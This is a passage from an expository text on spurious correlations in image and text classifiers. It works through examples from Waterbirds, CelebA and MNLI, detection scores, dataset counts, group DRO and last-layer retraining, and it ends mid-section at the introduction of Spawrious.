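Negative correlations are also useful. Păduraru and colleagues tested this with CLIP, which can classify a picture by finding the written description that fits it best. Plain descriptions such as "a photo of a landbird" gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.2% on Waterbirds. They then added concepts to the descriptions, as in "a photo of a landbird in the forest". Worst-group accuracy fell to 16.7% with only the positive concepts for each class, was 34.7% with only the negative ones, and rose to 50.3% with both.

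The drop to 16.7% makes sense because descriptions with only positive concepts always put landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. A landbird on a lake then matches the background of the waterbird descriptions. When each class has descriptions with both kinds of background, the bird has more influence on which description fits best. Păduraru and colleagues also suggest using a class's negative concepts to decide which new training pictures to collect or generate, such as landbirds beside boats.

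### Three or more classes

With more classes the changes still add up to zero, but one class's gain can come at the expense of any of the others. Suppose that a concept adds *d<sub>k</sub>* to the logit of each class *k*. Putting the new logits into the softmax formula gives the new probability:

$$p'_k = \frac{e^{z_k + d_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + d_j}} = \frac{p_k\, e^{d_k}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{d_j}}$$

The second step divides the top and bottom by the sum of the original exponentials, which turns each *e<sup>z<sub>j</sub></sup>* into *p<sub>j</sub>*. The probability of class *k* therefore rises only if *e<sup>d<sub>k</sub></sup>* exceeds Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>e<sup>d<sub>j</sub></sup>*. This sum is the average of the factors *e<sup>d<sub>j</sub></sup>*, weighted by each class's original probability.

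In an invented example, a model has the classes "ambulance", "fire truck" and "peafowl", and a firefighter in the picture adds 1, 2 and 0 to their logits, respectively. Before the firefighter appeared, picture A looked most like a peafowl and picture B most like a fire truck.

| Class | Logit shift | Picture A, before | Picture A, after | Picture B, before | Picture B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
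| Ambulance | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Fire truck | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Peafowl | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

"Ambulance" starts at a probability of 0.30 in both pictures, and its logit increases by 1 in both, so its factor is *e*<sup>1</sup>, or 2.72. Its probability rises in picture A, where that factor is above the weighted average of 2.15, and falls in picture B, where it is below the weighted average of 5.35. The average is higher in picture B because "fire truck" already had a high probability there and the firefighter raised its logit more than that of "ambulance".

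The probability of "fire truck" rises in both pictures because it has the largest shift, and the probability of "peafowl" falls in both because it has the smallest. This would be true for any starting probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, since a weighted average lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers averaged. Only a class with an intermediate shift can become more likely in one picture and less likely in another, so this problem can't arise with only two classes.

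A raised logit therefore does not guarantee a raised probability. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the shifts (1, 2, 0) have the same effect as (0, 1, −1). In the second version, the firefighter does not change the logit of "ambulance", but the probability of "ambulance" still changes. *Distillation as Probability Transport* (2026) likewise points out that a training step in a language model can change a word's probability without directly changing its logit.

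For very small changes the condition is simpler. *ECSEL* (2026), which presents a method for building classifiers from explicit equations, derives that a feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's logit exceeds the average effect over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. This rule can give the wrong sign for large changes. If the three classes started at (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the average shift would be 0.9, below the shift of 1 for "ambulance". A tenth of each shift would raise the probability of "ambulance" slightly, from 0.300 to 0.302, but the full shifts would lower it to 0.24. Measuring only tiny changes would therefore lead to the conclusion that firefighters are positive for "ambulance" on this picture, although adding a whole firefighter would lower that class's probability.

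With three or more classes, then, the sign of a correlation can depend on which inputs are averaged. If half of the inputs were like picture A and half like picture B, the probability of "ambulance" would fall by about 0.03 on average, and firefighters would count as negatively correlated with the class. If more than about 65% were like picture A, firefighters would count as positively correlated with it, even though the model would be the same.

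Goyal and colleagues include this dependence in their definition of a concept's effect, which is an average over the images that some process generates. They point out that the process could be anything from ordinary street photography to pasting one fixed picture of a car onto existing images. For text, *CEBaB* (2022) similarly separates the effect of changing a concept in one given text from its average effect. The claim that firefighters are negative for "ambulance" is incomplete because it doesn't specify the images. A complete claim would be that adding a firefighter to photographs of vehicles lowers the probability of "ambulance" on average.

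### A score that removes the sign

Some measures of spurious correlation do not record the sign at all. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues proposed a "spuriousness score" for each pair of a class *c* and an attribute *a*. To find attributes, they used a captioning model to describe every training image and took the nouns and adjectives from the captions, which gave 144 attributes for Waterbirds. They then compared the classifier's accuracy *M* on training images of class *c* that have the attribute with its accuracy on those that lack it (written *â*):

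$$\gamma(a,c) = \tanh\left(\left|\,\ln \frac{M_{c,a}}{M_{c,\hat a}}\,\right|\right)$$

The tanh function compresses the result to between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means that the two accuracies are equal, that every image of the class has the attribute, or that none does.

Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 98% of landbirds pictured with a forest and 70% of those pictured without one. The ratio of the two accuracies is 1.4, its logarithm is 0.34, and the score is 0.32. If the classifier instead identifies 70% of landbirds pictured with a pool and 98% of those without one, the logarithm is −0.34. The score uses the absolute value of the logarithm, so it is again 0.32, although the forest helps the classifier recognise landbirds and the pool hinders it.

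In a model that Zheng and colleagues fitted to Waterbirds with standard training, "pool" had the highest score for "landbird", and the top ten also included "boat", "pond", "surfboard", "beach" and "water". They explain that a pool in a picture of a landbird tends to push the prediction towards "waterbird", because it is related to water backgrounds. A reader who took the list as cues for recognising landbirds would get the direction of most of the correlations wrong. The top ten for "waterbird" include "stream" and "forest", and the scores don't show whether a stream made the model more or less likely to predict "waterbird". "Building" is in the top ten for both classes.

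The attribute names can also be inaccurate. The water backgrounds in Waterbirds are oceans and natural lakes, so the "pools" were probably natural water that the captioning model misdescribed. Zheng and colleagues report that in CelebA, the model gave the attribute "christmas tree" to portraits whose backgrounds merely had similar colours.

Zheng and colleagues removed the sign because they wanted to find images on which the classifier might be unreliable and use them to retrain it. For this purpose, an attribute that lowers accuracy matters as much as one that raises it. On Waterbirds, retraining with their score gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 79.2% for the same formula without the absolute value. But when they left out tanh and used only the logarithm, the signed version did better, at 85.1% compared with 82.9%. The pattern was the same on CelebA, with smaller gaps.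 The absolute value may therefore help only in combination with other choices. The results also concern how to retrain a model, which doesn't require knowing how each concept affects it.

Because the score uses accuracy, it can also miss a learned correlation. If a pool lowered the probability of "landbird" from 0.99 to 0.60 in every picture, the classifier's answers and accuracy would stay the same. A classifier that got every training image right would have a score of 0 for every attribute, however much its probabilities depended on the background.

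Subtracting one accuracy from the other would keep the sign. Wang and colleagues had done this in 2022 with their "spurious gap", the accuracy on the images that show a class's usual cues most strongly minus the accuracy on those that show them least. *SpurLens* later applied the idea to language models that take images. To check its automatic detection of cues, it recomputed the gaps for 20 pairs of objects and cues from human judgements of whether each cue was present. The two sets of gaps had a correlation of 0.988, which is very close agreement on which gaps are larger. But adding a constant to every gap wouldn't change the correlation, so on its own it can't confirm the sign of a gap near zero.

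### When a positive concept is missing

A model that relies on a positive concept can also make mistakes when the concept is absent. If forests raise the landbird logit, a landbird photographed elsewhere doesn't get that increase, and the bird's own features may not be enough for the model to recognize it. Zheng and colleagues based their score on this effect, since they expected a classifier that relies too much on an attribute to do badly on images of the class that lack it. Wang and colleagues found that the accuracy of ImageNet models was 10 to 30% lower on pictures without the usual cues.

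The toy classifier still recognised the sparrow without the foliage because the conical bill had a value of 1. Suppose another landbird's bill is partly hidden and has a value of −0.3. With foliage, the landbird logit is 0.31 higher than the waterbird logit, and the probability of "landbird" is 0.58. Without foliage, the landbird logit is 0.39 lower, the probability is 0.40, and the classifier predicts "waterbird". It does so even if the picture contains no water or other feature that suggests a waterbird.

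With many classes, the wrong answer itself may give a clue to the cause. If a concept raises only one class's logit, by *d*, then the formula for several classes simplifies to

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k\, e^{d}}{1 + p_k\,(e^{d} - 1)}$$

*Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on how people choose their ties in a social network, uses an update of this kind and credits it to Ben-Akiva and Lerman (1985). In this special case, raising the logit always raises the probability. Removing the concept lowers the probability of class *k* and multiplies all the others by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. If the model then makes a mistake, it predicts the class that was in second place, which may differ between pictures. By contrast, a concept that is present and positive for a wrong class pushes all the pictures towards the same induced class, as firefighters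 in a picture push the prediction towards "fire truck".

Waterbirds has only two classes, so a model that misclassifies a landbird on a lake must label it "waterbird". The image has water in the background and no forest, so we can't tell from the mistake alone whether the water or the missing forest caused it.

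## Evidence from counting concepts in the training data

Anyone who knows the label and the concepts of each example can look for dataset-level correlations by counting. Waterbirds is an easy case because Sagawa and colleagues chose every background. Their reported total and smallest group size agree with the four counts from Zheng and colleagues.

| | Land background | Water background | All pictures |
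|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |
| Share of landbirds | 98.4% | 14.8% | 76.8% |

The share of landbirds is 21.6 percentage points higher among pictures with a land background than in the whole training set, and 62.0 points lower among pictures with a water background. The first difference is smaller because land is the more common background, appearing in 74% of the pictures.

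### The odds ratio

A single number for the whole table is the odds ratio. On land there are 3,498 landbirds to 56 waterbirds, which makes the odds of "landbird" 62.5. On water the odds are 184 to 1,057, or 0.174. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{3498/56}{184/1057} = \frac{3498 \times 1057}{184 \times 56} \approx 359$$

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no correlation, and a value below 1, such as the 1/359 for "waterbird" on land, means a negative correlation. The odds ratio of 359 for "landbird" on land is easy to mistake for a ratio of shares. The share of landbirds is only 6.6 times as high on land as on water (98.4% against 14.8%). The odds ratio is much larger because odds grow without limit as a share approaches 100%.

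The advantage of the odds ratio is that it doesn't depend on how many birds of each kind the collection has. If 95% of each kind are on their usual background, the odds ratio is 19 × 19, or 361, whatever the mix. The ratio for Waterbirds differs from 361 only because the number of pictures in each group has to be whole. The difference between the two shares does depend on the mix. It is 83.6 points in Waterbirds, but would be 90 if the two kinds of bird were equally common.

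The disadvantage of the odds ratio is that small cells have a large influence on it. If a program had labelled the backgrounds and mislabelled 2% of them in each group, it would have moved about 70 landbirds from land to water and 21 waterbirds from water to land. The odds ratio would drop from 359 to 187, while the difference between the shares would fall only from 83.6 to 78.4 percentage points. Errors of this size are hard to avoid in most image collections, where nobody has recorded the concepts and a program has to find them.

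### Concepts from an embedding

In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) find the concepts in a picture from its embedding. CLIP places pictures near texts that describe them, so their method, SpLiCE, can write a picture's embedding as a sum of the embeddings of a few words.

It starts with a vocabulary of the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of pictures from the web. Bhalla and colleagues leave out near-duplicates and pass the rest through CLIP. They then choose a weight for each word by solving

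$$\min_{w \ge 0} \; \lVert Cw - z \rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \sum_i w_i$$

Here *z* is the picture's embedding and each column of the matrix *C* is the embedding of one word or phrase. The first term measures how far the weighted sum of word embeddings is from *z*. The second term penalizes the total weight, which pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, and a higher λ leaves fewer words. Bhalla and colleagues set λ so that 5 to 20 words remained. They also ruled out negative weights, because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. Before fitting the weights, they subtracted the average picture embedding from the pictures and the average word embedding from the words, since CLIP puts pictures and texts in separate regions of the space.

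Adding up the weights over all the pictures in a class gives a profile of the class. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the top ten concepts for "woman". The only clothing in the top 50 for "man" was "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Bhalla and colleagues looked through the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 in the "woman" class showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. They did a similar study of "desert" in the classes "camel" and "kangaroo". A correlation depends on which classes are compared. If deserts were equally common in both classes, they would help to tell camels from dolphins but not from kangaroos.

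The weights describe CLIP's embedding of a picture, which does not exactly match the picture's contents. The profile of ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers consists of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". This describes a black retriever with a poodle's coat well, but anyone who used the weights to count poodles would find them where there are none. For another picture, the list included the text on a sign, so a sign that reads "beach" might count as a beach. The approach also assumes that embeddings add up. To check this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank one and tried to rebuild the combined picture's embedding from the embeddings of its two parts. The result had a cosine similarity of about 0.76 with the real embedding, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. Adding is a reasonable approximation, but the profiles are better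 used as a list of things to check by eye than as a count, and the 70 pictures of women are firmer evidence than the weights that led to them.

### Concepts from captions

Researchers can also find concepts in captions, as Zheng and colleagues did when they collected nouns and adjectives for their spuriousness score. Zhao, Kumano and Yamasaki (2024), in *Language-guided Detection and Mitigation of Unknown Dataset Bias*, use a language model to choose among the words. In their method, Lg, the captioning model BLIP first describes every training picture. GPT-4 then proposes, for each class, words that appear disproportionately often in that class's captions, and CLIP checks each proposal against the pictures.

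The check uses the similarity between a word *w* and a picture *x*, which is the product of their normalised embeddings. Let *S*(*w*, *c*) be the average of this similarity over all the pictures of class *c*. With *K* classes, the class-specificity score is

$$S_{\text{specific}}(w,c) = S(w,c) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c' \neq c} S(w,c')$$

A word scores highly if it fits the pictures of one class better than those of the others. Zhao and colleagues keep the five highest-scoring words per class for Waterbirds and CelebA, and most of the words for Waterbirds describe the background. Without the comparison between classes, the lists for landbirds and waterbirds both contained "bird", and those for blond and non-blond people both contained "person".

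But the score doesn't separate class-neutral concepts from core features. One of the keywords for "blond" is "blonde hair", and one for "waterbird" is "seagull". Someone still has to decide which words are part of the class's definition, as Păduraru and colleagues do with their filter.

The averaging causes a different problem. To see it, assume that a word's similarity is higher by a fixed amount *g* for pictures that show the concept than for those that don't. With two classes, the score then simplifies to

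$$S_{\text{specific}}(w,c) = g\,\big[P(C=1 \mid Y=c) - P(C=1 \mid Y\neq c)\big]$$

Let *g* be 0.10. "Forest" appears in 95% of landbird pictures and 5% of waterbird pictures, so it scores 0.09. If boats appeared in 2% of waterbird pictures and no landbird pictures, "boat" would score only 0.002, although every picture with a boat would show a waterbird. A concept found in 55% of one class and 50% of the other would score 0.005 and rank above "boat", although it is almost useless as a cue. Summing SpLiCE weights over a class has the same effect. Class averages favour common concepts, so a rare one can disappear from the list even if every picture containing it has the same label.

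Both methods also depend on what the models can describe. Zhao and colleagues note that captions seldom mention hair length, so Lg would probably miss a correlation between long hair and gender. A researcher could ask the captioning model about hair, but would have to suspect the correlation already. Captions can also fail completely on images other than ordinary photographs. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023), which also extracts words from captions, reports that an older captioning model, ClipCap, described chest X-rays with phrases such as "broken nose". Its captions for aerial photographs were accurate but useless, for example "city from the air".

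*GELDA* (Kabra, Lewis and Balakrishnan, 2023) does not use captions. It gives a language model a short description of the subject, such as "a photo of a bird", to generate a list of attributes, and a program then checks each picture for them. This method found background attributes that were confounded with the class labels. But because the language model generates the attributes from general knowledge of the subject and not from the pictures, the list might never include a peculiarity of one collection, such as the hospital tokens in the X-rays.

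A more recent method, *MAVias* (2025), again starts from the images. A tagging model lists everything it can name in each image, and a language model picks out the tags that define the class. The remaining tags are potential biases. For instance, one image of a chihuahua also has the tags "car", "driveway", "leash" and "yard". Tagging each image separately preserves rare concepts, although averaging the tags over the class can lose them. Tagging this way also produces many more candidates, most of which are probably harmless.

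### Words that give away the label

Concepts in text are easier to count because a program can search for words. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, divided MNLI by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Of their 206,175 training pairs, only 1,521 were entailments whose hypothesis contained one of these words.

They took the four words from Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, who had studied MNLI and an older dataset of the same kind, SNLI. The makers of both datasets showed paid workers a premise and asked them to write three hypotheses, one for each label. Gururangan and colleagues suspected that the workers had fallen into habits, and looked for them with a statistic called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

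$$\text{PMI}(w,k) = \log\frac{P(w,k)}{P(w)\,P(k)} = \log\frac{P(Y=k \mid w)}{P(Y=k)}$$

The second form is the logarithm of the ratio of the two sides of the formula for a dataset-level correlation. PMI is positive if the label *k* is more common among sentences that contain the word *w* than among all sentences.

On its own, PMI gives the highest scores to words that occur once or twice and happen to have the same label each time. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. If the three labels are equally common, a word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, has a PMI of 1.10 before this step. Adding 100 to each count makes the share of contradictions 103 out of 303, which lowers the PMI to 0.02. The PMI of a word with 2,400 contradictions in 3,000 occurrences falls only from 0.88 to 0.82.

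The four negation words were strongly associated with contradiction. So were "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity in the premise, and "cat", probably because many premises in SNLI describe photographs of dogs. Vague words such as "animal", "outdoors" and "least" (as in "at least") were associated with entailment, and additions such as "tall", "sad" or "because" with neutral. Hypothesis length was also correlated with the label. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailments.

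Some of these habits may come from the instructions, which gave SNLI workers an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". The entailed hypothesis generalized this to animals outdoors, and the neutral one added a purpose, that the puppies were running "to catch a stick". Generalizations and added purposes are both common in the data.

No single word covers much of either dataset. In SNLI, each of the five words most typical of contradictions appears in at most 3.2% of them, and in MNLI the highest figure is 7.6%. To measure the combined effect of such words, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on single words and pairs of neighbouring words from the hypothesis, without the premise. It got 67.0% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI right, compared with 34% and 35% for always choosing the most common label. Nobody can tell whether "A woman is not taking money"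 follows from a premise without reading the premise, so most of this gain must come from how the workers wrote. The classifier's score measures how well the wording predicts the labels in the data, whether or not any other model uses the same clues.

### Should any single word predict the label?

In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, Merrill and colleagues argue that in tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Their main example is "amazing". Most film reviews that contain the word are positive, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and works out the meaning from the whole sentence. Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if each label is equally likely given any one word, so with two labels *P*(*Y* | *w*) is always 0.5. They accept that a system for sorting real reviews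 can benefit from using "amazing", but their objection applies to tests of whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

Real data will depart from this ideal because people choose their words unevenly. Gardner and colleagues model this by imagining a person who draws texts from a perfectly balanced collection and discards a share *r* of those that combine "amazing" with a negative label. For every positive text containing the word, 1 − *r* negative ones remain, so positive texts make up 1/(2 − *r*) of all texts containing it. If the person discards 5%, that share is 51.3%.

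To detect such departures, they use a test for proportions. If a word occurs *n* times and a share *p̂* of those occurrences have the label in question, then

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share expected in a competency problem, one third for SNLI. The larger *z* is, the less plausible it is that chance produced the difference. With 28,000 different words, many would look unusual by luck alone, so Gardner and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate of 1% by the number of words. A word then needs a *z* of about 5. If 80% of a word's occurrences have one label, about 26 occurrences are enough. If the share is 35%, it takes 20,000.

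Many words in SNLI passed this threshold, including some that PMI would rank low because their shares are close to a third. The words with the strongest evidence for "neutral" were "for" and "to". Because *z* grows with the square root of *n*, even a slight bias becomes significant in a large enough dataset. The 51.3% in the example above would be detectable after about 38,000 occurrences, but it would hardly help anyone guess the label.

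Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the definition puts very different correlations in one class. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive label. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the label alone, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. He works through a toy language in which every sentence names a food, then has a linking phrase such as "is" or "isn't", and ends with an adjective. Only the last two parts affect the sentiment. A number α between −1 and 1 controls how often pizza gets praise and sushi gets criticism, so that

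$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{pizza}) = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}$$

With α = 0.8, 90% of the sentences about pizza are positive, though replacing "pizza" with "sushi" would never change a sentence's label. The correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, and it could have the opposite sign in a dataset that reflected different tastes.

Conversely, a count of single words in the toy language can miss the words that determine the label. Suppose "is delicious", "isn't delicious", "is disappointing" and "isn't disappointing" are equally common. Then half of the sentences with "delicious" are positive, as are half of those with "isn't". Neither word predicts the label by itself, yet changing either one reverses it. The toy language meets the standard of Gardner and colleagues only when the phrases are balanced in this way. Eisenstein expects almost every word in real language to correlate with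 the label to some degree, and concludes that only knowledge of the task can show which of these correlations are a threat.

Joshi and colleagues point out that Eisenstein's criterion, that the label should stay the same when the word changes, fails for words such as "not". Eisenstein himself notes that neither criterion gives a reason to treat negation differently from adjectives, although correlations with negation first drew attention to the problem in text.

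In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) question the single-word view's suggestion of balancing the data until the correlations vanish. They argue that too little balancing will leave some correlations in place, while too much will remove meaningful signal. For example, a dataset could balance "not" and "good" separately and still let the phrase "not good" predict a negative review. Phrases can predict labels just as single words can, so there is no obvious point at which to stop balancing. If every combination of words were balanced, the text would contain no information about the label.

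Attempts so far partly support their scepticism. Gururangan and colleagues observed that deleting all contradictions with "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, which would reverse the correlation instead of removing it. Gardner and colleagues applied their test to texts edited by hand. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the edits reversed the answer somewhat less than half the time, and afterwards nearly all the words passed as balanced. In a collection of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the correlations were as strong as before, which makes sense because a person who turns a positive review into a negative one will replace "amazing" with something like "dreadful". Balancing single words is possible, but it depends on details of the editing that are easy to get wrong.

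Much of the dispute is about what a dataset is for. The word "amazing" is close to a core feature for someone sorting reviews, but a distraction for someone testing a model's comprehension. Eisenstein's position fits better with the definition based on class-neutral concepts, under which counting can only identify a word as a possible spurious feature.

### The same counts, different models

Even a correct count of a class-neutral concept does not show whether a model relies on it. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same kind of network in several ways on the same 4,795 pictures, so the odds ratio was 359 each time. Standard training for 300 passes through the data gave a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on the test set. A much stronger penalty on large weights lowered it to 21.3%, and stopping after a single pass lowered it to 6.7%. A single pass with group DRO, a method that minimises the loss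 of the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss, gave 86.0%. All four networks had average accuracies between 93% and 97%. Reliance on the background is not the only thing that can lower worst-group accuracy, since a small group is also harder to learn from, but a gap of 79 points between models with identical training data suggests that they relied on the background to different degrees.

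Counts can still suggest which correlations a model may have learned. Gardner and colleagues took the 50 words with the highest *z* for each label and the 50 with the lowest, and gave them one at a time to ALBERT, a language model trained on SNLI. The high-*z* words raised the probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points more than the low-*z* words for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a similar model trained on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2.2 points. The model trained on SNLI had therefore learned at least some of the correlations, including weak ones. But each input was one word paired with an empty sentence, which does not occur in the training data, and Gardner and colleagues caution that the same words may have a different effect in a full sentence.

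## Evidence from training sets with a planted correlation

A researcher who controls the training set can test whether a model relies on a correlation, which counting examples can't show. The researcher plants a correlation in the training data, trains a model, and measures its accuracy on a test set where the correlation doesn't hold. If the model relied on the correlation, its accuracy should fall.

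Waterbirds follows this design, with a 95% pairing of bird and background in training and an even split in testing. Suppose a model has accuracy *a* on pictures with the usual background and *b* on counterexamples, whichever kind of bird they show. Moving from new pictures in the training proportions to the evenly split test set lowers its accuracy by

$$(0.95a + 0.05b) - (0.5a + 0.5b) = 0.45\,(a - b)$$

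A model that uses only the background has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so it loses 45 points. A model that ignores the background should have nearly equal values of *a* and *b* and lose almost no points. With *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.75, the loss is about 11 points.

### Training on the worst group's loss

Sagawa and colleagues used Waterbirds to compare standard training with group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation). In standard training the 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the pictures and have little influence on the average loss. Group DRO instead minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest one:

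$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} -\ln p_{y_i}(x_i;\theta)$$

Here *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of training pictures in group *g*. A group of 56 pictures can therefore matter as much as a group of 3,498. The method requires a group label for every training picture, so somebody must have identified the correlation beforehand. The trained model doesn't need group labels for new pictures.

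The 2019 results on the Waterbirds test set, in per cent, were as follows.

| Training settings | Standard training, average | Standard training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, 300 passes through the data | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| A single pass | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

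With the default settings, standard training and group DRO both classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. The loss was then close to zero in every group, so group DRO had little left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does no better than standard training in this situation. That fits their results on CelebA, where both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, but on Waterbirds group DRO's worst-group accuracy was still 17 points higher.

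The gap between 100% on the training pictures and 60.0% on new ones also suggests that the standard network had memorised some of the counterexamples. It could correctly classify a particular gull in a bamboo forest without learning to recognise gulls in forests. Accuracy on the training set is therefore a poor measure of how much a network relies on the background.

The strong penalty prevented the networks from fitting every picture, and the two methods led to errors on different pictures. Standard training produced poor results on the counterexamples, with an accuracy of only 35.7% on the worst group in the training set. Group DRO reached 97.5% on its worst training group.

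The same test works on CelebA and MNLI, where nobody planted the correlations, because researchers knew which concept to group the examples by. With early stopping, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 25.0% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 66.0% to 77.7% on MNLI. The MNLI figure is harder to interpret because the concept is negation, which a good model has to use.

### Retraining only the last layer

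A network with low worst-group accuracy may have failed to learn what the birds look like, or it may have learned this but given the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguished between these explanations in 2022 by retraining only the last layer.

They first trained a network in the standard way, then froze it and discarded its last layer. They trained a replacement layer on equal numbers of examples from each group in the validation set, so that the background no longer predicted the label. The new layer was a linear probe on the frozen embeddings, with a penalty meant to remove irrelevant features. They repeated this with ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the group DRO results they cite for comparison.

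| Dataset | Standard training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

The embeddings stayed the same, so they must already have contained most of the information needed to recognise a gull in a forest. On Waterbirds, the average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. This drop is expected because the average weights the groups by their training proportions, which raises the score of a model that uses the background.

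Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a network on pictures of birds on plain grey backgrounds. After standard training with the 95% pairing, its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test pictures and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained on grey backgrounds did only slightly better on the grey pictures, at 95.5%.

Some of the first network's information about birds probably came from ImageNet, since the networks were trained on it before Waterbirds. However, Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results without pretraining when they used simpler images, each with a handwritten digit above a second picture. The digit was the planted cue, and the second picture determined the label. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a probe could still recover the second picture's class with high accuracy.

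A network can therefore "learn" a concept in two senses. It *represents* the concept if its embeddings contain enough information to detect it, and it *uses* the concept if its predictions depend on it. The definition of a learned spurious correlation concerns use, because Δ<sub>*k*</sub> depends only on the predicted probabilities. Replacing the last layer of the Waterbirds network changed how much its predictions depended on forests, but not how well it represented them. Detecting "forest" in an embedding is therefore not enough to show that the network has learned a spurious correlation.

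Le (2025), in *Out of Spuriousity*, reports a similar result for whole networks. A fully trained network contains a subnetwork that uses only core features. Extracting it requires an additional loss function, much as the new last layer requires further training. Both results show which features were available in the original network, and it may not have used all of them.

### Stronger and weaker correlations

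Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with an even split between backgrounds. Strengthening the correlation in the training data lowered worst-group accuracy, from 91.9% with the even split to 73.8% with the 95% pairing and 38.4% with no counterexamples.

The network trained with the 50% pairing is also a better baseline than perfect accuracy. The network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 75.2% on the worst group of ordinary test pictures, about the same as the network trained with the 95% pairing, even though it can't have learned the pairing from grey pictures. Unfamiliar backgrounds may have lowered its accuracy, or it may have picked up associations from ImageNet. A score of about 75% is therefore weak evidence that a network learned a correlation from Waterbirds. The 18-point gap between the networks trained with the 50% and 95% pairings is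 much stronger evidence, since the pairing was what differed between their training sets.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied how the strength of a correlation affects a different kind of error. A bird classifier will assign one of its two classes to any picture, even one without a bird. To avoid this, a program can compute a score from the logits and reject pictures that score too low. Ming and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures passed. The false positive rate is the share of unfamiliar pictures that also passed.

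They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 70% or 90% of each kind of bird had its usual background. They then tested them on land and water scenes without birds, and on pictures with neither birds nor the usual backgrounds. The false positive rates, in per cent, were:

| Unfamiliar pictures | 50% pairing | 70% pairing | 90% pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water without birds | 59.9 | 74.2 | 74.4 |
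| Other scenes (iSUN collection) | 19.7 | 43.2 | 57.4 |
| Numbers (SVHN collection) | 15.3 | 25.5 | 43.9 |

Ming and colleagues conclude that a stronger correlation makes detection much worse for all these pictures. The evidence is weak for the scenes that share the birds' backgrounds. Each rate is an average of four runs with a standard deviation of 12 to 13 points, so the rise from 59.9% to 74.2% is about 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance. The rate rose almost no further at a correlation of 90%. The trend is clearer for the other pictures, but pictures of numbers contain no forests or lakes, so reliance on those backgrounds doesn't directly explain the trend.

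Their results on scenes without birds are more informative about reliance. The networks labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the empty land scenes "landbird". Since there was no bird in the picture, the difference must have come from the scene. This is evidence that the networks learned a positive correlation between water and "waterbird", but not necessarily a large one. When nothing else in the picture favours either class, even a slight effect on the logits can decide the label.

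### Equal correlations, unequal reliance

Two correlations of the same strength can also affect a model very differently. *Spawrious*, a collection of generated dog pictures from Lynch and colleagues, provides an example. It has two designs, each with easy, medium and hard versions.

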